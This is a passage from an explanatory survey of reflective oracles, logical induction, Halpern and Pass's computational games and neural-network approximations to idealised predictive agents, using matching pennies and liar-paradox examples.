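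This program can run, and it needs no shared oracle, but it responds to a single simulated move instead of working out a best reply. Suppose Even and Odd, the players in matching pennies, each play heads 5% of the time and otherwise simulate the other and play the winning reply to the simulated move. Even ends up playing heads about 53% of the time and Odd about 50%, close to the equilibrium. In the uneven version, where Even gets only 1/2 for matching on tails, the winning replies are the same, so the players behave as before. But in equilibrium Odd would now play heads only a third of the time, and against Odd's actual play Even could gain by always playing heads. This kind of simulation ignores the size of the payoffs, which a reflective oracle takes into account.

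Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An ordinary program can calculate these probabilities.

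A logical inductor can also handle a form of the liar paradox. For each day, there is a statement that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these statements converge to 1/2. The inductor doesn't need to randomise, because its prices don't have to be exactly right. Each statement is either true or false, but the price is so close to 1/2 that no trader can reliably profit from the difference.

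Logical induction gives no useful limit on how long its probabilities take to become accurate. Wyeth notes that the leading methods for assigning probabilities to uncertain computations outperform every polynomial-time method but take exponential time.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass instead let players' payoffs depend on the computation they use. In their model, a game may have no equilibrium if randomising lowers a player's payoff. For example, suppose players in matching pennies lose 0.01 whenever they flip a coin. A player willing to mix heads and tails must expect the same winnings from both, so always playing heads would earn 0.01 more. Neither player will therefore randomise in equilibrium, but matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomising. If both players flip coins, neither can gain more than 0.01 by stopping, so an approximate equilibrium still exists. Agents with a reflective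 oracle avoid this problem only because the oracle's random answers lower their payoffs no more than its certain ones do.

### Learned predictors

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests that a neural network trained on data from interacting agents could be a practical counterpart to its idealised predictor. The paper also compares its agents, which predict a few steps ahead and choose the best action, to MuZero, a family of game-playing AI systems that learn a model of their environment and search within it.

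The ideal agent learns from one unbroken history, whereas developers usually train networks on batches of separate episodes. A network that fits recent data too closely may fail to anticipate agents that are still learning. According to the paper, any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, which raises the question of whether its benefits would then fade gradually or disappear.

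Training may also fail to find a correct forecast when one exists. Suppose the liar machine draws an action at random from the network's forecast of what it will do, then does the opposite. A forecast of 1/2 is correct, but retraining the network on the behaviour of programs that use its forecasts is similar to repeatedly revising the softened oracle's answers, and the forecasts could oscillate in the same way.

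A search of papers and web pages up to December 2026 found no working implementation of a reflective oracle, although it did not cover code repositories. Wyeth announced *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* in a 2025 post, *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, which lists new theorems and definitions but no software. Kusum's 2026 work takes the oracle as given. Wyeth now doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how agents should reason with limited computing power, but thinks studying approximations to AIXI may still lead to progress.

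*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* leaves open how separately built agents could reach roughly consistent predictions without a shared oracle.
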